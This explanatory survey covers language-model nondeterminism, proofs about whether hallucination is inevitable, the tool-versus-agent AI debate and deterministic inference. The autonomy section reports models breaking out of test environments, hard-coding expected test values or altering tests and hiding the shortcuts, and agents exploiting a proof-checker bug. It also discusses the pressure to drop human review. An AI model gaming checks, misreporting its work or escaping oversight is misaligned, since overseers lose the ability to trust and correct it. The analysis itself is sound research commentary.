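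Differential privacy requires randomness because, by definition, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any answer only slightly. Without noise, every answer has a probability of 0 or 1, which cannot change slightly, so the database would have to give the same answers whoever was in it. A company can make its answers reproducible by generating the noise from a secret seed, but its privacy guarantee then depends on the secrecy of the seed and the strength of the generator. It also needs fresh noise whenever the data change. If it adds the same noise to the total payroll before and after a new employee joins, anyone can subtract one figure from the other to find the employee's salary.

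### Repeatable but unpredictable

A system with no random element can still be very hard to predict. SHA-256, a standard function for checking that a file is intact, always turns the same text into the same 256 bits, but changing one letter of the text changes about half of them, as its designers intended. Language models respond more smoothly to small changes in their input, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change can switch which one is picked.

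In a made-up example, a model receives the question "Can I take this tablet with milk?" and gives "Yes" a logit of 1.52 and "No" a logit of 1.50. For "Is it OK to take this tablet with milk?" the two logits are swapped. Greedy decoding always produces a yes for the first wording and a no for the second, and the rest of each reply follows from its first word. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce a yes 50.5% of the time for the first wording and 49.5% of the time for the second. In this example, sampling is less repeatable than greedy decoding but less sensitive to wording.

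Repeatability helps a tester reproduce a failure but not find one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to a similar prompt.

Repeatability also does not make an answer true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. With a fixed seed, it would have given the same wrong date three times, and the user would not have seen the answers disagree. Such disagreement is a sign of guessing, and researchers already use it to detect hallucinations.

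### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof that hallucination is unavoidable. It treats a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, and counts every other output as a hallucination. It then lists all the questions and all the models of a given kind, including every stage of each model's training. A small invented version of the list has three models and three questions.

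| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models. If the right answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, every model is wrong infinitely often.

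*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models. But the argument doesn't use probability and applies equally to a model that never samples. The paper's own proof of infinitely many errors also has a slip, though Xu and colleagues' version is sound. To choose which model to contradict at question k, the paper takes the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the construction guarantees only one error per model.

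The result is weaker than the title suggests, because the truth in the bottom row depends on the models' answers. That truth is computable, so some program outside the list gets every question right. The theorem therefore shows that no single training procedure can learn every possible truth. Xu and colleagues also argue that real models must hallucinate because the formal world in the proof is part of the real one. This doesn't follow, since a model that would fail in some constructed world might still be right about ours.

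A better argument relies on particular hard problems. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Mohsin and colleagues add that any model forced to answer yes or no must get infinitely many such questions wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, someone could put the corrections in a table, and the model plus the table would do what Turing proved impossible. Xu and colleagues list further problems that would take current models too long, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. Some entries on their list depend on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

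All of these failures depend on the premise that the model must answer. A model asked to list 2⁵⁰ strings could reply that the list is too long to write. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that use databases or other tools in addition to their training examples.

### Counting errors or measuring how often they happen

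Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single ground truth, which no program can compute, about which every model is wrong infinitely often. They respond by measuring success by the probability that a user asks a question the model gets wrong, rather than by the number of such questions.

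An infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the rest makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error less than once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, some training method can make the probability of error as low as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their method is rote memorisation, in which the program stores question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for anything it hasn't stored. If 99% of questions fit into 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, their formula gives a requirement of about 10³⁴ examples to bring the error rate below 3%. They also show that no method could do much better without assumptions about language. So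 the diagonal argument doesn't explain the errors people actually meet, but the result gives no practical way of removing them.

The proof counts the memoriser's blank output as an error. If a blank counts as abstention instead, the memoriser never hallucinates, however little data it has.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, disputes a different premise, that future questions will resemble the training data. He compares a model to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day it is slaughtered. He is right that no finite experience guarantees that the next prediction will be correct, but this is true of every forecaster, human or machine, and it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong.

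### Facts that appear only once

The statistical results start from how developers train language models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. Their main premise is that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in ordinary text.

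If half of all statements about lunches in ordinary text are missing from a calibrated model's training data, the model must produce unseen statements about half the time when it writes about lunches. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all the new statements it produces about lunches are false.

The share of unseen statements is not directly observable, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. With n training documents, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

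hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

For a perfectly calibrated model with a million documents, half of the facts seen once and a million falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes a calibrated model that receives no prompt and samples in proportion to its probabilities. Greedy decoding breaks the calibration premise, because without a prompt it would produce the same statement every time, and that statement might well be true. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for errors about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic, or that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles.

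Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They prove that a model that produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation, will with high probability hallucinate, and that more training data alone won't prevent this. The converse also holds in their setting, where the training data contain only truths, so every hallucination is an innovation. Their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but wrong for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can correctly write 14,159 + 26,535 = 40,694 without having seen that sum before.

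Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that receive prompts and may reply "I don't know", by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognising them. Any language model can be used to test whether a statement is valid, by accepting statements it gives more than a certain probability. If no test can separate true birthdays from false ones, a model that writes birthdays must also make errors, at roughly twice the test's error rate.

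For facts with no pattern, the result depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Suppose this is 20% for birthdays, there are 100 million training examples, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. For a calibrated model, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2 ÷ 364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000) ÷ √100,000,000 ≈ 0.18.

They also construct a calibrated model that errs on at most about 20.1% of questions, so the bound is close to exact. However, the theorem needs a large sample. It gives no guarantee with 10,000 examples, because the last correction is then about 0.9.

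The theorem applies to a base model, the product of the first stage of training. That stage rewards matching the distribution of text, so a model that was badly calibrated in the relevant sense could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. Later stages are optimized for other goals and often reduce calibration. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The program is much narrower than a chatbot, but it shows that a system can answer questions without hallucinating.

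### Rewarding abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after the later stages of training because of the tests developers use to judge them. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess always has a better expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for abstaining.

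They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows a model for which p is 60%.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
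|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ordinary grading, which counts only right answers, ranks the older model higher. If each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4. The newer model's 49 fewer errors seem to more than make up for its two fewer right answers, though the models differ in other ways, so abstention may not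 explain the whole gap.

Models vary widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names, with explicit permission to answer "NA". The rate of false answers ranged from 0.5%, for the small model gpt-5-nano, to 92%. However, a program that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly, so the test doesn't measure how much knowledge a cautious model withholds.

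Bowen Xu objects that nobody wants a machine that answers only what it has memorised. In Xu's example, a system told that x × 2 = x + x and that 1 + 1 = 2 should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a fair point against rote memorisation, but a system can also answer what follows from its information and decline to guess at what doesn't, such as a birthday it has no record of.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, includes what is lost by abstaining in his theorem. He models the parts of a network as bidders who compete to shape the answer, and proves that under certain conditions the answer can't be truthful, use all the relevant knowledge, avoid unearned confidence and be the best available all at once. Despite the title, he states that this does not prove that every model or every query must fail, and that an overconfident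 answer may be correct. In his example, a model has information that two countries held trade talks but not about how they ended, and it can say exactly that. The drawback he mentions is that users may find the reply irritating.

### How much a system that never errs must leave unanswered

A system can avoid all errors by abstaining on every question, so the useful measure is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, April 2026) shows that in some subjects, a system that is never wrong must leave some answerable questions unanswered. For example, a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication proves some sentences, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. The paper shows that no program that always stops and is never wrong can answer every sentence that the axioms prove or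 refute.

He relies on a classical theorem, but a direct argument shows why, assuming the axioms are true. For any such program, logicians can write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "this program does not answer yes to G". Answering yes would make G false and answering no would make it true, so either answer would be wrong. A program that never errs must therefore abstain, which makes G true. G is also provable from the axioms, because the program always stops and a proof can follow its run step by step. The program has therefore left a provable sentence unanswered. A programmer could add G as a special case, but the amended program would have its own such sentence.

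The premise that the program always stops is essential here. A program that searches through all possible proofs, answering yes when it finds a proof and no when it finds a refutation, is never wrong and eventually answers every question that the axioms can settle. It runs forever on the rest. In practice, users would set a time limit and treat unfinished cases as abstentions, and a longer limit would leave fewer unfinished cases.

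The obstacle also disappears in simpler subjects. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a method exists that correctly decides whether any sentence is true, but it can take impractically long, so Xu and colleagues list this subject among their hard problems. Imamura's theorem does not estimate how often anyone would ask a question like G. It also places no limit on questions about birthdays. A system with an accurate register can answer these without error for everyone in it and abstain only on people who are missing from it.

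## Arguments that capable AI must become autonomous

The dispute over "tool AI" is about whether a very capable system could only give advice and leave every action to others. People who doubt this have different reasons. Some argue that a good enough adviser would recommend letting it act on its own. Others argue that training produces agents whether or not developers want them, and others only that agents will outsell tools.

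### A planner that only advises

The proposal comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-directed, would not recommend an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), the institute meant a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected such a machine to pursue some built-in goal, so it was looking for a safe one. Karnofsky objected that the institute had ignored how most software works.

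Karnofsky distinguishes between tools and agents. Both first calculate what action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and some good alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

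The proposal works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky believed they could do this in nearly all modern software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. He conceded that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human mind without understanding it, might rule out a tool mode.

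The separation is still possible in language-model agents, since a programmer can have the software that carries out the model's requests show them to a person instead. Karnofsky's other expectation, that a tool would make its reasoning transparent by displaying the options and their scores, has held up less well. A large neural network usually contains no readable list of scored plans, so its user may get the advice without a reliable account of what produced it.

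Karnofsky also answered three objections. The first was that AGI will come from software that rewrites itself and so must be an agent. He replied that a tool could become a better tool through a set number of rounds of improvement. The second was that a planner must act to gather data. He replied that it could propose what to collect and wait for approval, and that people could later skip the reviews that had proved unnecessary. The third was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He accepted that they might, but thought the remedy was security measures to stop them.

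### When the best plan is to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool AI like Karnofsky's may not remain a tool. Suppose the user asks it for the best realistic plan for reaching some goal. The best plan makes the most effective use of everything the user controls, including the AI, which is unusually good at getting results. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. The plan need not make this explicit. It might create an agent as a side effect, or ensure that people always consult the tool and follow its advice.

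Suppose a charity asks a planning program how to deliver the most mosquito nets next year. The charity will deliver 100,000 nets if staff approve every order, and 130,000 if the program places the orders and redirects the trucks by itself. The program ranks the autonomous plan first, which is the correct answer to the question. The director can still choose the plan with staff approval and deliver 30,000 fewer nets, or ask for the best plan in which staff approve every order.

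Armstrong's further conclusion, that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, doesn't follow. A program that ranks plans by the number of nets delivered has no preference about which plan the director adopts, unless its developers or its training gave it one. If it has no such preference, the argument supports only a prediction about what a good adviser would recommend, and the tool becomes autonomous only if people take the advice.

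One commenter under the post objects that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would stop. The reply is that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains, which is right. Someone in the same discussion concedes that the argument certainly holds in a toy example but that nobody has shown how far it generalises. Another commenter worries that people will turn a tool into an agent gradually, through small changes that each look sensible at the time. This seems a more likely route to autonomy than a single dramatic recommendation. Skipping reviews that have proved unnecessary, as Karnofsky himself suggests, would be one of those small changes.

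### Faster workers and better learners

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes two separate arguments, one about competition and one about learning.

The argument about competition relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, so no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The table shows the same effect in an invented office where a person spends 30 minutes reviewing each decision.

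| Time the AI takes | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times as fast |
| 18 seconds | 30 minutes 18 seconds | 18 seconds | 101 times as fast |

The review takes half an hour in every row, but an impatient company gains more by dropping the review as the AI gets better.

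Reviewers may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer help. Around 2000, a person could still add a good deal by choosing among the moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. The example is a good one, but a person who supervises a chess program is there only to improve its moves. Someone who signs off on loans or prescriptions is also there to take responsibility, and faster software doesn't replace that.

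Gwern concludes that buyers will prefer agents to AI that only gives advice, unless the agents are considerably worse, because people want the task done for them. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but says that the market pressure to adopt them will always exist.

The more ambitious argument is that a system learns more when it can choose what to try next. A fixed set of data contains little about rare situations, whereas such a system can go straight to what it doesn't know. Random movements of a robot arm would almost never grip an object, so a recording of them would contain almost no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can make progress. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human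 games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can limit itself to communicating, and it can do better when other actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

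Even when those conditions are met, the proof does not show that autonomy is essential. A cook allowed to use every ingredient can do at least as well as one forbidden to use nuts, but many good meals contain no nuts. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

The argument about learning also depends on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern's list includes a network's choice of which part of its input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design itself. Nearly all of this happens inside a computer, and much of it before anyone uses the finished product. AlphaGo had to play against itself to become strong, but the finished program could list the moves it rates highest and let a person choose. The argument therefore supports giving systems freedom to act during training much more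 strongly than it supports the claim that they must act without people afterwards. It applies more directly to jobs where a system has to keep learning from the real world while it works.

Gwern is right, though, that a tool can have large effects without acting. So many drivers follow route planners that the advice changes the traffic, and critics have accused these programs of making some areas worse. Drivers are free to ignore the advice, but hardly any of them check it.

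### Does training for effectiveness produce drive?

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. They reason that training keeps whatever worked, and that harder and longer tasks require more initiative. They also say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so they can't make a system docile just by wishing it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only a tendency, which doesn't rule out an effective system without drive.

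Their examples show models doing things nobody asked for. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports that in programming tasks the model occasionally produced the exact values the tests expected instead of a general solution, or altered the tests. Some users said the model also hid such shortcuts in other files.

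*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path to artificial superintelligence, describes a similar case in a group of agents. The agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

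These cases are good evidence that training can produce more initiative than developers intended. But all of these models came from developers who rewarded finishing tasks, and the models were using tools to work on tasks when they misbehaved. The supplement doesn't compare them with equally capable systems whose training rewarded only accurate answers, and that comparison would be needed to show that effectiveness itself produces drive.

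Drive is also different from autonomy. A persistent model that can only print text for a person to read is less autonomous than a simple script that runs unattended. Drive matters because it may make limits on a system harder to enforce.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them. They cite announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI. These announcements support the claim about the market, but they are little evidence of whether agency would appear in a company's models if the company tried to avoid it.

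### Designs for capability without agency

Eric Drexler disputes the prediction that the market will favour agents. His 2019 report describes general intelligence as a comprehensive range of AI services. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects tools for narrow fields to win out economically despite the benefits of agency. He doesn't dismiss the danger from agents, however. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who could build well-behaved general systems, whether or not out of tools, could probably build badly behaved agents with the same methods. Useful AI services could therefore show that agents are unnecessary for most jobs without preventing anyone from building one.

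In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called the Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). In their view, a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals by design, and it can only calculate probabilities.

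By their definition, a program that learns only to give accurate probabilities when sorting photographs of cats and dogs has no goal, because it has no preference between the two. If its developers artificially give cats twice the weight of dogs, it has a goal. By the same standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals, though later training usually gives it some.

The Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An "inference machine" then averages over these theories to calculate how probable a given answer to a question is. Given the world model, each question has exactly one correct probability. A perfectly trained system would have to output that probability, so it couldn't pick an answer in order to influence anyone. Its training uses a fixed body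 of data and changes only its internal numbers, so it can't get a better score by changing the world.

Bengio and colleagues also explain how agency might return. The simplest way is for a user to write a program that repeatedly queries the model about what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers and feeds back the results. This is the ordinary agent loop with a different model inside, so the whole system can pursue goals even if the model has none. Agency could also come from the training objective. If developers rewarded accuracy over the long term, the system could do better by making the world more predictable. And because a real network only approximates the correct probabilities, some room for choice remains.

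Self-fulfilling predictions are a subtler problem. Suppose a government asks whether a bank will fail and publishes the answer. If the forecast is 90%, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails nine times out of ten, whereas if it is 5%, they stay calm and the bank fails one time in twenty. Both forecasts are accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. That question has a single answer, but it differs slightly from the government's question, which is whether the bank will fail once the forecast is published.

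They would also have a second copy of the system block any answer that is too likely to cause harm. They say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. When they made this proposal, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small, specialised problems, so the Scientist AI was a research plan and not a working counterexample. Counterexamples already exist for some narrower jobs. For instance, programs can predict the shapes of proteins far better than people can, without having to act on anything.

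Genewein and colleagues hold that even superhuman capability can in theory exist without agency. They point to systems that only answer questions, the Scientist AI, and "myopic" systems that look only a short way ahead. These are proposals, so the claim rests on the lack of a known obstacle, not on a demonstration. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is still a kind of agent whose actions are its answers. If it aims to reduce its future errors, it has an incentive to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

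Whether superintelligence requires an agent depends partly on definitions. Genewein and colleagues base their idea of general intelligence on a measure that scores an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, so the most intelligent possible system is an agent by definition. But an agent in this sense can be a machine that only prints answers, so the definition doesn't imply that the machine acts without people. They expect autonomy for a practical reason: human feedback is slow and expensive. They think the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous.

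### Putting a number on the incentive

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy might gain from agents. It uses a model to compare two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any worker's or researcher's job, and their number grows with investment in computers. Since nobody knows most of the relevant quantities, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges.

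| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of the economy in 2045 (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's annual growth rate averages 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's. By 2045, its economy is about 3.6 times as large, though Sytsma says three times in one place and nearly four in another.

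Sytsma says that the difference in growth compounds to this result, but an extra 3.8 points a year for 20 years would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large. The average is higher because in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. The median difference in growth is 2.6 points, which compounds to about 1.7 times, still an enormous gain but less than half of the headline figure.

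Much of the gap also follows from the assumptions. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, because the size of the human population limits growth in Tool World by definition. Agents in the model are one to ten times as productive as the average human worker, while tools raise a researcher's output by 10% to 90%. Even so, tools come out slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The model assumes that Agent World has solved its safety problems, and it leaves out unemployment, political resistance and rivalry between countries. Sytsma therefore presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast.

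Tool World and Agent World also differ in what their AI systems can do, as well as in what they are allowed to do. Tool World has only narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World has general ones that can replace people. Neither world includes a system that could do any job but needed a person's approval before acting, so the 3.8 points do not measure what would be lost by requiring that approval.

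Sytsma also calculates that the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on the attitude to risk, to make up for the growth lost until 2045. Sytsma describes this as a relatively modest threshold, and a society that took the risk of catastrophe seriously might gladly accept that loss of growth. But in the median case, agents that can start to multiply themselves one year earlier are worth about 60% of a year's GDP, which is a strong reason to hurry.

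### When an incentive works like a necessity

An incentive to make AI autonomous doesn't make autonomy necessary, because a company can still choose otherwise. If it doesn't let its AI act without approval, it still has a working product, though perhaps a slower and less popular one. By contrast, no programmer can choose to beat the mathematical limit on how fast a list can be sorted by comparison. In the terms of this report, autonomy is therefore avoidable with a trade-off, however large the trade-off may be.

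An enforced rule can stop businesses from acting on a strong incentive. Any pharmacy could attract customers from its rivals by selling antibiotics without a prescription. Where the law forbids every pharmacy from doing this and inspectors enforce it, the rule survives because pharmacies that obey do not lose business to competitors. A rule that a person must approve certain actions of an AI system could survive for the same reason.

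Incentives to adopt a technology can make adoption effectively necessary when those who refuse don't survive. Genewein and colleagues call this "military–economic adaptationism", a term from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Countries and organisations that adopt technologies that increase their wealth and power tend to survive and expand, while those that resist lose influence or disappear. Eventually only adopters remain, even if all of them would have preferred a world without the technology. Bengio and colleagues likewise believe that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous AI.

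This mechanism works only if competition is intense, adopters gain a large advantage and no authority can bind all the competitors. A single company may therefore be unable to avoid autonomy, while a legislature whose rules cover all the companies in a market may be able to choose whether to allow it. A country whose military rivals ignore such rules may also find autonomy hard to avoid. Sytsma's model includes only one economy, so it can't estimate pressure from rival countries.

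The advantage must also outweigh the losses from failures. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading went disastrously wrong, as an example of how losses can mount before people find the fault. Competition can eliminate firms for giving their software too much freedom as well as too little.

Rules on AI are harder to enforce than rules on antibiotics. Anyone with access to a capable model can write the loop that turns it into an agent, and an inspector may never see that code. A rule that applies only to model makers could therefore leave users free to add autonomy themselves.

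The incentive to build agents, unlike a necessity, weakens as tools without agency become able to do more jobs nearly as well. Bengio and colleagues think that global coordination is the only way out of the race towards agents, but that countries will find it easier to agree if systems without agency can provide many of the same benefits.

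## Experiments that make language models repeatable

Neither greedy decoding nor a saved seed prevents numerical variation in a language model's answers. Since September 2025, several teams of engineers have built servers that eliminate this variation, so it is not essential to language models. The teams aim for deterministic inference, in which the same prompt, settings and seed always give identical logits and text. It remains unclear how much this slows inference and under what conditions the guarantee holds.

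### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Language models commonly calculate in BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078125, so a result between them rounds to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, shows how the same three numbers can have two different sums, depending on the order in which they are added.

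| Order of addition | After the first step | Exact result of the second step | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 (rounded from 1.0016) | 1.0027 | 1 |

In the top row, the two small numbers combine into a number just large enough to round up. In the bottom row, each is lost to rounding when added separately. Sums with more terms allow more outcomes. Thinking Machines added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A single logit depends on a long series of sums, many with thousands of terms.

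Thinking Machines ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results agreed to the last bit. This is evidence against a popular explanation for why the order of additions changes from one run to the next, that a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times and add their results as they arrive. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that whole models also give identical results, as long as the hardware, the software, the number format and the division of work between GPUs stay fixed. One exception is the H100, an NVIDIA GPU. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that it gave varying answers even to a single request running alone, until they switched off a default component.

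The usual cause is the server's load, which determines the size of the batch. A GPU runs each operation with a small program, called a kernel, whose order of addition depends on the size of the job. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core chip adding up rows of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If one row is waiting, each core takes half of it, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows are waiting, each core takes whole rows and adds from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d.

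The resulting difference in rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of a model that wrote identical text until the next token could be "know" or "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked different words. Rounding can produce a gap of nearly six percentage points because BF16 is coarse. For logits between 16 and 32, its smallest step is 0.125, and one step multiplies the odds between two tokens by e^0.125, or about 1.13, which is also the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

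In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much texts differ after such a flip by running 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server handling many at once. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it.

### A thousand answers to one question

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, at temperature 0. The server returned 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the answers kept diverging after that.

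The engineers then replaced the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums. The new kernels are batch-invariant, which means they add in the same order however many requests are waiting. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was the hardest to make batch-invariant. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary attention kernel might divide the work into four parts of 250 to keep idle cores busy, and into fewer parts when the server is busier. The new kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, so it divides this text into three full pieces and one of 232 whatever the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

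This shows that a language model's output doesn't have to vary on a shared server. In a separate speed test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, still 62% longer than the ordinary software. Thinking Machines had put little work into speed and blamed much of the delay on unfinished software, so these figures are a poor estimate of the smallest possible slowdown.

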